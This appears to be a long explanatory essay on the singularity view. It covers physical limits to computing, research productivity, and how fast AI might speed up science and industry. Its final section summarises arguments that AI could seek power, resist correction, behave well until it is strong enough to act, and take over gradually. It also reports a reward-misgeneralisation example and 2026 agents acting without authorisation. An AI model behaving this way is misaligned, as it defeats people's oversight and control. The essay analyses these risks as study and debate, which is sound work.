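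### How far away the physical limits are

Computing offers the clearest way to measure how much room remains, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to go somewhere, so it ends up as heat in the surroundings. Rolf Landauer showed that this takes at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

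Current chips use far more energy. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre full of its Vera Rubin chips can perform 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that such an operation erases about ten bits, since two 8-bit numbers go in, one comes out, and the steps in between erase a little more. On that assumption, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the chips use about five million times as much. Closing that gap would take about 22 doublings of efficiency.

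Engineers may never get that close. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. They also estimate that chips of the present type can reach only about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022, though this figure could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction. One obstacle is that a chip has to charge the wires between its transistors, and the charge needed per centimetre of wire has barely changed in the last decade or two. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

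Most of the five-millionfold gap therefore cannot be closed without a new kind of hardware. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) reports that magnetic logic elements have operated near Landauer's limit in experiments, but a useful computer also has to move and store data and correct errors.

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can, in principle, run in steps that erase nothing, so even the five-millionfold figure is not a final limit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on speed. The faster a system changes from one state to another, the more energy it needs. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

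No one is likely to build such a machine. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and even with very few errors, removing them would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, while a single Rubin chip performs fewer than 10¹⁷ on 8-bit numbers. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach these limits.

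Other technologies have much less room for improvement. Large electric motors already turn about 95% of their electricity into motion. The best silicon solar cells convert about 27% of sunlight, so even a perfect cell would be less than four times as efficient. For technology to advance as much as the singularity view expects, much of the progress has to come from new kinds of devices or from making existing ones far more cheaply.

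### Molecular machines and new combinations

Living cells prove that some machinery far beyond current engineering is possible. A ribosome assembles proteins from genetic instructions, one amino acid at a time, and a bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes under good conditions. Some bacteria make ammonia from nitrogen in the air at ordinary temperatures, while fertiliser factories need several hundred degrees and very high pressure.

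These examples show that known laws permit such machines, but they are weaker evidence of what engineers could build. Eric Drexler argued that machines could assemble almost any stable structure atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that atoms are too sticky, and any mechanical fingers too bulky, for such precise work. Cells avoid the problem by using enzymes, but these mostly work in water and make a limited range of materials, and nobody has shown that something like a ribosome could build a jet engine.

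Another argument that many discoveries remain is that inventors can combine existing ideas. The steps in a twenty-step manufacturing process can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. Someone who had tried one order every second since the universe began would have tested less than a fifth of them. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules.

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on such combinations in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He concluded that people's ability to turn a huge number of possible ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth more than their ability to think of new ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes the possible combinations as recipes. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, so every new ingredient doubles their number. Twenty ingredients allow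 about a million recipes, and forty about a trillion.

When Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, his fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. We can't tell from the number of possible combinations how many are worth having.

There is better evidence that combining ideas matters in practice. Jones cites research showing that more than 75% of American patents in recent decades drew on a new combination of existing technologies, up from 50% in the 1800s. More than 80% of the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. But Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombining old ideas keeps progress going or crowds out more original ones.

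Nick Bostrom calls the end of this process technological maturity. A civilisation reaches it when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest levels it could feasibly achieve. Bostrom also conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Technology can have an end and still be far from reaching it, and Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how far.

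Detailed engineering studies can give a better idea of how far current technology is from maturity. In one study that Epoch AI describes, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg started from a published design for a self-copying space probe and a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. If they are even roughly right, current technology is nowhere near mature.

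### One-time inventions and growth that levels off

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the most valuable inventions may already be in the past. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, running water, the car and other inventions of the same period changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Homes went from freezing in winter and stifling in summer to comfortable all year, and better heating cannot repeat that gain. Passenger travel sped up from the pace of a horse to the speed of a jet by about 1958, and has hardly become faster since.

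Many needs can only be met once, as Gordon says, but his list covers needs that inventors have already met. People still age, fall ill and die. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing would be another one-time invention, and probably worth more than central heating. His argument that little room for improvement remains is therefore stronger for comfort and travel than for technology as a whole.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money, accepts that computers can help improve computers and that growth may look exponential or even faster for a time. He argues that under known physics this growth must eventually level off, because the number of particles people can reach limits how much information they can process. Even if civilisation spread outward at the speed of light, that number could grow only with the cube of the time elapsed. After a thousand years, doubling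 the volume reached would take another 260 years, and much of it would be empty space.

This rules out endless exponential growth, but the singularity view needs only a few years of extremely fast progress. The 22 doublings between current chips and Landauer's limit could all take place on Earth. Szabo's argument would count against rapid near-term progress only if technology were already close to the top of the curve.

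### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on how hard discoveries have become. The paper measures research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of researchers is estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment also raises the count.

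The eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from this study. Similarly, research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold in forty years, but yields did not grow any faster. In medicine, the number of new drugs per unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

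Thorstad cites other studies with similar findings. One found that American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Another found that agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by more than 60% from 1971 to 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth.

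Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose researchers raise a field's yield from 100 units of corn to 102, which is growth of 2%. If they later raise it from 150 to 152, growth is only 1.3%, so their productivity appears to have fallen by a third even though they added the same amount of corn. In absolute terms, chip research has become much more productive. Capacity doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds over 100,000 times as many transistors.

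Both measures are valid, but for different questions. Percentages are the right way to test whether steady exponential growth requires ever more research, and it clearly does. They are less useful for judging whether discoveries have become less valuable.

Another criticism is that the figures reflect much besides the difficulty of finding ideas. The figure for the whole economy uses total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for additional workers and machines. Total factor productivity also changes with regulation, business conditions and measurement errors. For drugs, part of the rising cost comes from larger safety trials and from competition with good, cheap existing medicines. Drugs can therefore become more expensive to develop even if chemists find promising molecules as easily as before.

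A study of one product can also miss the invention that replaces it. A measure of steam engine research would have shown falling productivity just as electric motors were taking over. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this with data on whole companies and the whole economy, where productivity also fell.

*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that people outside academic economics have misunderstood the study, and that growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find if the workforce grows fast enough. On this view, a large new supply of artificial researchers becomes more valuable as ideas get harder to find.

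### Whether science has become less disruptive

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk gave 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents a score from −1 to 1 based on later citations. A paper scores high if later work cites it without citing the earlier papers it built on, as happened with the paper describing the double helix, and low if later work cites both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

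Other researchers dispute how much of this decline is real. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that a paper automatically gets the highest score if its database record lists no references. Such records are often errors and are more common among older papers. Holst and colleagues argue that these errors explain most of the decline. Park and his co-authors replied that scores still fall after they adjust for such records. Petersen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that reference lists have become longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the same sources. This lowers the score even if discoveries are just as original as before.

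The study's headline result tends to obscure its finding that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. This is consistent with each major discovery taking more work, but it doesn't suggest that major discoveries are running out.

### What a falling rate of discovery shows

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the careless fish near the surface get caught first. A falling catch per hour could mean that the pond is almost empty, or that it is full of fish in deep water. Studies of research productivity measure the equivalent of the catch per hour. They show that each discovery takes more effort than the last, but this can happen even when an unlimited number remain.

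Jones's recipes show how this can happen. If researchers test recipes at random and use only the best one, then after K tests the chance that the next recipe sets a new record is about 1 in K, however many untested recipes remain. Records therefore become rare because the current best is so good. The size of each improvement depends on how common outstanding recipes are. The table applies Jones's formulas to a case where researchers have tested a trillion recipes and then test a million times as many.

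| How quality varies among recipes | Best recipe after the extra tests, compared with before |
|---|---|
| It has a fixed upper limit, with recipes spread evenly below it | practically the same |
| Bell curve | about 1.2 times as good |
| Exponential (outstanding recipes are rare) | 1.5 times as good |
| Pareto with exponent 4 (outstanding recipes are more common) | about 32 times as good |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (more common still) | 1,000 times as good |

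The number of remaining recipes is the same in every row, so a huge stock could produce either small gains or spectacular ones. Jones thinks the evidence favours the rows where outstanding recipes are rare. If they were common, a steady flow of valuable ideas would be enough for steady growth. But the yearly numbers of patents and scientific papers have risen greatly, as he would expect if each new idea adds only a little. These counts are weak evidence, though, because people also file patents and publish papers for reasons that have little to do with how useful the ideas are.

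If outstanding recipes are as rare as in the exponential case, nobody could get centuries of progress by testing recipes at random. An economy growing 2% a year becomes about 52 times as productive in two centuries. In Jones's model, this takes 52 times as many ingredients. An economy that started with 40 ingredients would need about 2,100, which can be combined into 2^2,100 recipes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

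Real progress has been possible because researchers don't test every combination. They use theory, simulation and experience to rule out most of the bad ones without trying them. Jones's model instead assumes that they learn the value of every combination that a new ingredient makes possible. The number of remaining discoveries within reach therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can judge an idea before they try it. AI could plausibly improve this judgment a great deal in some fields and very little in others.

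How much must be left to discover also depends on how much progress people would make without AI, because the singularity view compares AI's progress with centuries of theirs. If Gordon is right and progress is about to slow sharply, AI could fit a century of it into a few years without changing the world very much. The more dramatic versions of the view require many valuable technologies to be possible, such as cures for most diseases or cheap machines that copy themselves. An average over all of science cannot show whether they are. Epoch AI notes that people rarely work out how hard a specific technology would be to build, and suggests choosing one, defining it precisely and estimating what AI researchers would need to develop it.

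## How fast physical discoveries can be made

Discoveries can take a long time to make even when a field has many left. How long depends on the number of candidates, the share of them that work, how well theory narrows the choice, and the time and cost of each test.

If one candidate in a thousand works and nobody can tell which, researchers need a thousand tests on average to find one that does. If better theory lets them discard enough failures in advance that one in ten of the remaining candidates works, they need only ten. Better prediction alone therefore cuts the number of tests a hundredfold, but the time saved depends on how researchers arrange the tests. In this table, every test takes a year.

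| How researchers run the tests | Time for 1,000 tests | Time for 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 100 at a time | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 at a time | 1 year | 1 year |
| In ten stages, each planned from the results of the one before, with all the tests in a stage at once | 10 years | 10 years |

A laboratory that can run only one test at a time gets the full time savings from better prediction. A laboratory that can run a thousand at once saves no time on this project, though it can use the freed equipment for 99 others. If the work has ten stages that must be done in order, neither better prediction within each stage nor more equipment shortens it. To shorten it, researchers would have to predict the result of a whole stage well enough to skip it, or find a test that takes less than a year.

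### Kelly on thinking without experiment

Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that the first AI smarter than humans appears on 12 February 2045, and expects "not much" to happen the next day. He is replying to a scenario in which such an AI works out how to design proteins within hours and orders them from laboratories by email. Two days later, it receives parts that assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology.

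Kelly answers that nobody can learn how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

In his later essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that simulation does not avoid this problem, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check it against the real thing. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

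He is probably right about complete simulations, but useful predictions rarely need them. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except how it moves. A simplified model works if the missing details don't affect the answer, but in much of biology nobody yet knows which details matter.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery significantly. His argument against the two-day scenario is strong, but he doesn't estimate how long the necessary experiments would take in total, so he leaves open whether a century of discoveries could fit into a decade.

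### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei rejects both instant transformation and the view that more intelligence would add very little. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Research limited by something other than intelligence gains little from more thinking, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

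Amodei lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, shortages of data, the predictability of complex systems, what laws and people allow, and what physics allows. He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, for example by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year arguably drives more than half of all progress. Most of these are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, the projects are often small, and many could have come years earlier. Many also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

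He therefore guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of a thousand years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. The ten-stage case in the table illustrates this limit. If each stage takes a year, only ten fit into a decade, however many teams are working.

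Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists found the underlying DNA sequences in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to turn them into an editing tool. They first had to discover that the sequences matched viral DNA, show that they protected bacteria, and identify the molecules that do the cutting, so the delay wasn't only a wait for one clever idea. But many bacteria grow overnight, so slow experiments can't explain most of the 25 years. More researchers could plausibly have finished the work much sooner.

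The example is a poor guide to fields where a single test takes years. The fact that the same people make several discoveries is also weak evidence that talent is what matters, because a first success brings money, staff and equipment for the next.

### Drug trials

Amodei thinks drug trials are slow in large part because they test drugs that barely work. Statistics supports this view, because the number of patients needed in a standard trial falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many. He points to the Covid vaccines, which worked very well and won approval within nine months. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in two days in January 2020, so even in this unusually fast case, testing and production took nearly all of the time.

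Ordinary drugs take far longer. In a 2021 report on trials from 2011 to 2020, the American trade group BIO and two data firms found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval. Only 7.9% of drugs that entered human trials were eventually approved. If AI could identify in advance which drugs would succeed, the same number of trials would produce almost 13 times as many new medicines. Each would still take about ten years, unless its effects were large enough to shorten its trials.

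Larger effects help less when the benefit or harm appears late. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill. Amodei concedes that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet. He suggests looking for biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show early whether a treatment slows ageing. Researchers would first have to show that a biomarker predicts how long people live, which could take many years.

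### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the argument to technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because the compute needed to run AI of a given ability falls about tenfold and the compute available for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has.

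They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. A rough check gives a similar figure. At 4% a year, human effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. Making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes ten times as much effort if researchers never duplicate each other's work, so effort must grow 500-fold. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes a hundred times the effort, so effort must grow 5,000-fold.

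Both figures are far below what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be available. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software. Even so, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

The argument's weak point is physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times as much thinking as their simple model implies. This works only if more thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise physical work limits the pace of research, just as the slow step limits the speed of the program in Thorstad's example. If physical work takes up a fifth of research time and nobody can speed it up, a century of progress takes at least twenty years.

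They reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of researchers' time planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They add that people could move from other jobs into running experiments, that robots could later take over, and that simulations could replace physical tests in some fields. These changes would plausibly let researchers waste fewer experiments and run more at once, but they wouldn't shorten a series of slow tests in which each depends on the last.

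Their remaining reply is that the slowest field doesn't limit the average. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth. This makes their conclusion easier to reach but also weaker. A reader who hears "a century of technology in a decade" is likely to imagine that it includes a century of medicine.

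### How fast robots and factories could multiply

More robots and factories would let researchers build more equipment and run more tests at once. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this expansion to happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers. Assuming AI has already automated all cognitive work, the robots and factories could together copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, very small machines build structures at the limits of what physics allows.

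Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure by a different method. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. In his model, Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, which these industries also produce. He calculates how fast the system could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers instead, doubling would take 20 months.

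These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of robots and machine tools. Starting from today's economy, which lacks that mix, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He assumes AI can do people's work, including physical work through robots, at a competitive cost.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the start of this process. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, are in shorter supply. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

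Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for useful robots surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so AI could speed up the expansion. But 10 million is small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If production were 10 million in one year and doubled every year, the total number built would pass a billion in the seventh year.

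Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so his economy could double every year without fast discovery, making only things that people already know how to make. This growth would help research mainly by adding capacity. At one doubling a year, a laboratory system that can run 100 tests at once could run 1,000 after a little over three years. That would greatly speed up searches in which the tests are independent, but not the ten-stage project.

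### What searches with AI have found

Mathematics shows how fast a search can go when checking an answer needs no physical test. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For these, people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

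OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, The Next Web reported. The collection includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Checking such work by hand can be very slow. Referees spent several years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The manuscripts show that AI can produce mathematics very fast, but it will take longer to establish how many of the results are correct and important. Fast progress in mathematics may also be weak evidence of fast progress in physical technology. This would be a version of the gap between narrow and broad capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

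Protein structure prediction is the best example of AI replacing a slow physical measurement. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a competition that compared predictions with unpublished experimental results. For about two-thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as the experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, which they say in some ways matches millions of researcher-years of experimental work.

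AlphaFold achieved one step in the scenario that Kelly mocked, but it also supports part of his argument. It was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. Few other fields have so much reliable data on a single well-defined question. Chemists can use a protein's shape to help design a drug that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether the drug will help a patient.

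In materials science, robots have made the tests themselves faster, but the results are disputed. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mixed and heated powders and software used X-ray measurements to identify the products. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

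The following year, a group including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that in about two-thirds of the cases the A-Lab had probably made a known material in which different atoms share the same positions at random, and the software had mistaken it for a new one with a regular arrangement. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the samples better.

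Mistakes like this matter more in a large search. If one candidate in a thousand works, and a test wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about ten of every eleven apparent successes are false. Robots that run the test a hundred times as fast also produce false discoveries a hundred times as fast, and someone then has to separate them from the real ones.

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have made a useful contribution, but the time it took doesn't show how long the discovery would take from the beginning. To measure the speed-up, researchers would have to record what information the AI had at the start and compare its time with that of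 a team that had the same information.

### What sets the pace in each field

The evidence for fast search is therefore good in a few fields and mostly theoretical in the rest.

| Kind of discovery | Is fast search by AI shown or only argued for? | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a computer can check | Shown | Compute, and people's judgement of which results matter |
| Protein structures | Shown, for proteins like those already studied | Experimental data on unfamiliar proteins |
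| New inorganic materials | Fast production shown, fast discovery disputed | Reliable identification of the products |
| Laboratory methods in biology | Argued for, with individual examples | The growth of cells and animals, from days to months |
| Drugs and treatments for ageing | Argued for | The course of disease in people, and the rules for trials |
| Large machines and power plants | Argued for | Construction and permits |

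People can change some of these limits much more easily than others. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months, and a government could decide to work that fast. But a government cannot speed up a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

Construction is somewhere in between. The European laboratory CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and announced in 2012 that it had used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, almost fifty years after physicists had predicted the particle. Even cleverer physicists would have needed such a machine to confirm the prediction. But Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory that takes two years or more to build in most Western countries could take as little as six to nine months in China. Much of the time spent on large projects may therefore be due to how people organise the work, and AI could help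 to reduce that time.

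## Whether humanity survives creating far more capable AI

Humanity could fail to survive in two ways that matter to the singularity view. Civilisation might collapse before anyone builds far more capable AI, or humanity might build it and then not survive what the AI does or what people do with it.

A nuclear war or a pandemic could cause a collapse before far more capable AI is built, and would then be a defeater in Chalmers's sense. This risk matters more the longer such AI takes to arrive. If such a catastrophe had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance would be about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a century. Someone can therefore almost ignore the risk if they expect research-capable AI within a decade, but not if they expect it in a hundred years. A catastrophe that people survived, such as a war that destroyed the main chip factories, might only delay AI.

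Whether people would survive the AI itself is much more disputed. AI systems could escape human control and pursue aims that conflict with human ones. People could misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon or seize power over a country. States competing to lead in AI could go to war, or take risks that none would take alone. Many writers also count it as a failure if humans survive but permanently lose any say over their future.

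### Carlsmith's argument from power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the case for danger into six premises. It considers AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands how gaining power would affect those plans. More money, computers and influence would help such a system achieve almost any aim, and being switched off would not. If its aims differ from what people intended, it therefore has a reason to gain power and resist correction. It could then work against the people trying to correct it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

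Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such AI at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
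| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He is very uncertain about all these numbers. With low and high values for the premises, the 2021 result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

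The singularity view already assumes that people build very capable AI. Carlsmith's first two premises in 2021 were that such AI becomes feasible and that people have strong incentives to build it. If we treat both as certain, his other figures give about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. This estimate covers only AI that seeks power on its own, not misuse by people.

The premise about difficulty depends on how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well, but they do not directly choose or understand the aims that produce it. Carlsmith still gives this premise only a 40% probability, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might work well, and partly because tests should reveal many faults before anyone uses the system. He is also cautious about the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a complete loss of power, because that is roughly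 the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and people would respond long before losing everything.

Splitting an argument into many premises can make the final probability estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Carlsmith acknowledges this and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. But he notes that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which could push his estimates up.

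### The stronger case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that disaster is close to certain. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot specify its aims.
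2. Training produces aims that match the developers' wishes in training but come apart from them elsewhere.
3. Very few of these aims are best served by a world with thriving humans in it.
4. A superintelligent AI would win any conflict with people.
5. People can practise only on AI too weak to defeat them, so their methods must work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

More intelligence would not solve the problem. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AI that can improve itself probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like, just as a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined does not necessarily become kinder.

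Good evidence supports the second step. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. Its training rewarded only opening chests, but when researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. The third step has much weaker support. The AI's learned aim was wrong but close to the intended one, and nobody has shown that such small errors grow into aims incompatible with human survival.

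The fifth step depends on how suddenly AI becomes strong enough to defeat humanity. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, experience with one is a better guide to the next.

### Making AI safe step by step

Many people who reject this conclusion expect developers to find and fix faults as AI improves. Carlsmith himself describes how increasingly severe failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as normal technology, also expect slow adoption to leave time for such corrections. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose building AI that does research with people instead of improving itself alone. They think this would be safer and would also speed up research.

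Correction works only if people notice failures and can recover from them. Carlsmith points out that an AI with harmful long-term aims might behave well until it had enough power to act on them. Safety measures may also cost money or reduce performance, so careful developers could fall behind careless ones.

In 2026, AI agents from leading companies repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised, in some cases affecting outside organisations. These incidents show that current safeguards can fail even at companies that look for such failures, but not that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power or that people could not regain control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes that people still disagree about how much responsibility lies with the AI and how much with those who instructed it and set up its environment. The incidents gave developers faults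 to fix, as the step-by-step approach requires, but Conitzer doubts that anyone had clearly anticipated several of the failures.

### Whether intelligence becomes power

Another reply is that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have little power. Luuk argues that for a catastrophe to happen within weeks, a superintelligent AI has to exist, have or quickly gain the necessary knowledge, quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and then use it harmfully. If gaining the knowledge requires slow physical experiments, the catastrophe can't happen that quickly.

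Luuk allows two main exceptions. A dangerous system might already exist behind a weak barrier, or the AI might be able to do everything it needed on computers. Barriers can help even when the work is digital. In his simulations of digital research, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten steps required slow authorisation. Luuk therefore wants governments and companies to limit what AI may do and know, as well as how intelligent it is.

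These obstacles make a sudden takeover less likely, but offer much less protection against a gradual one. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. If companies and armies hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, they remove the obstacles themselves.

The comparison with other species is also weaker than it first appears. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

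### Whether the danger depends on an explosion

A third reply is that the danger depends on an intelligence explosion that nobody has observed. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that no AI had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years after Good's essay. People had produced every major new design, and attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. He thinks talk of extinction distracts the public from existing harms, such as surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

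He also cites rising research spending alongside shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The best systems gained 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a score already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

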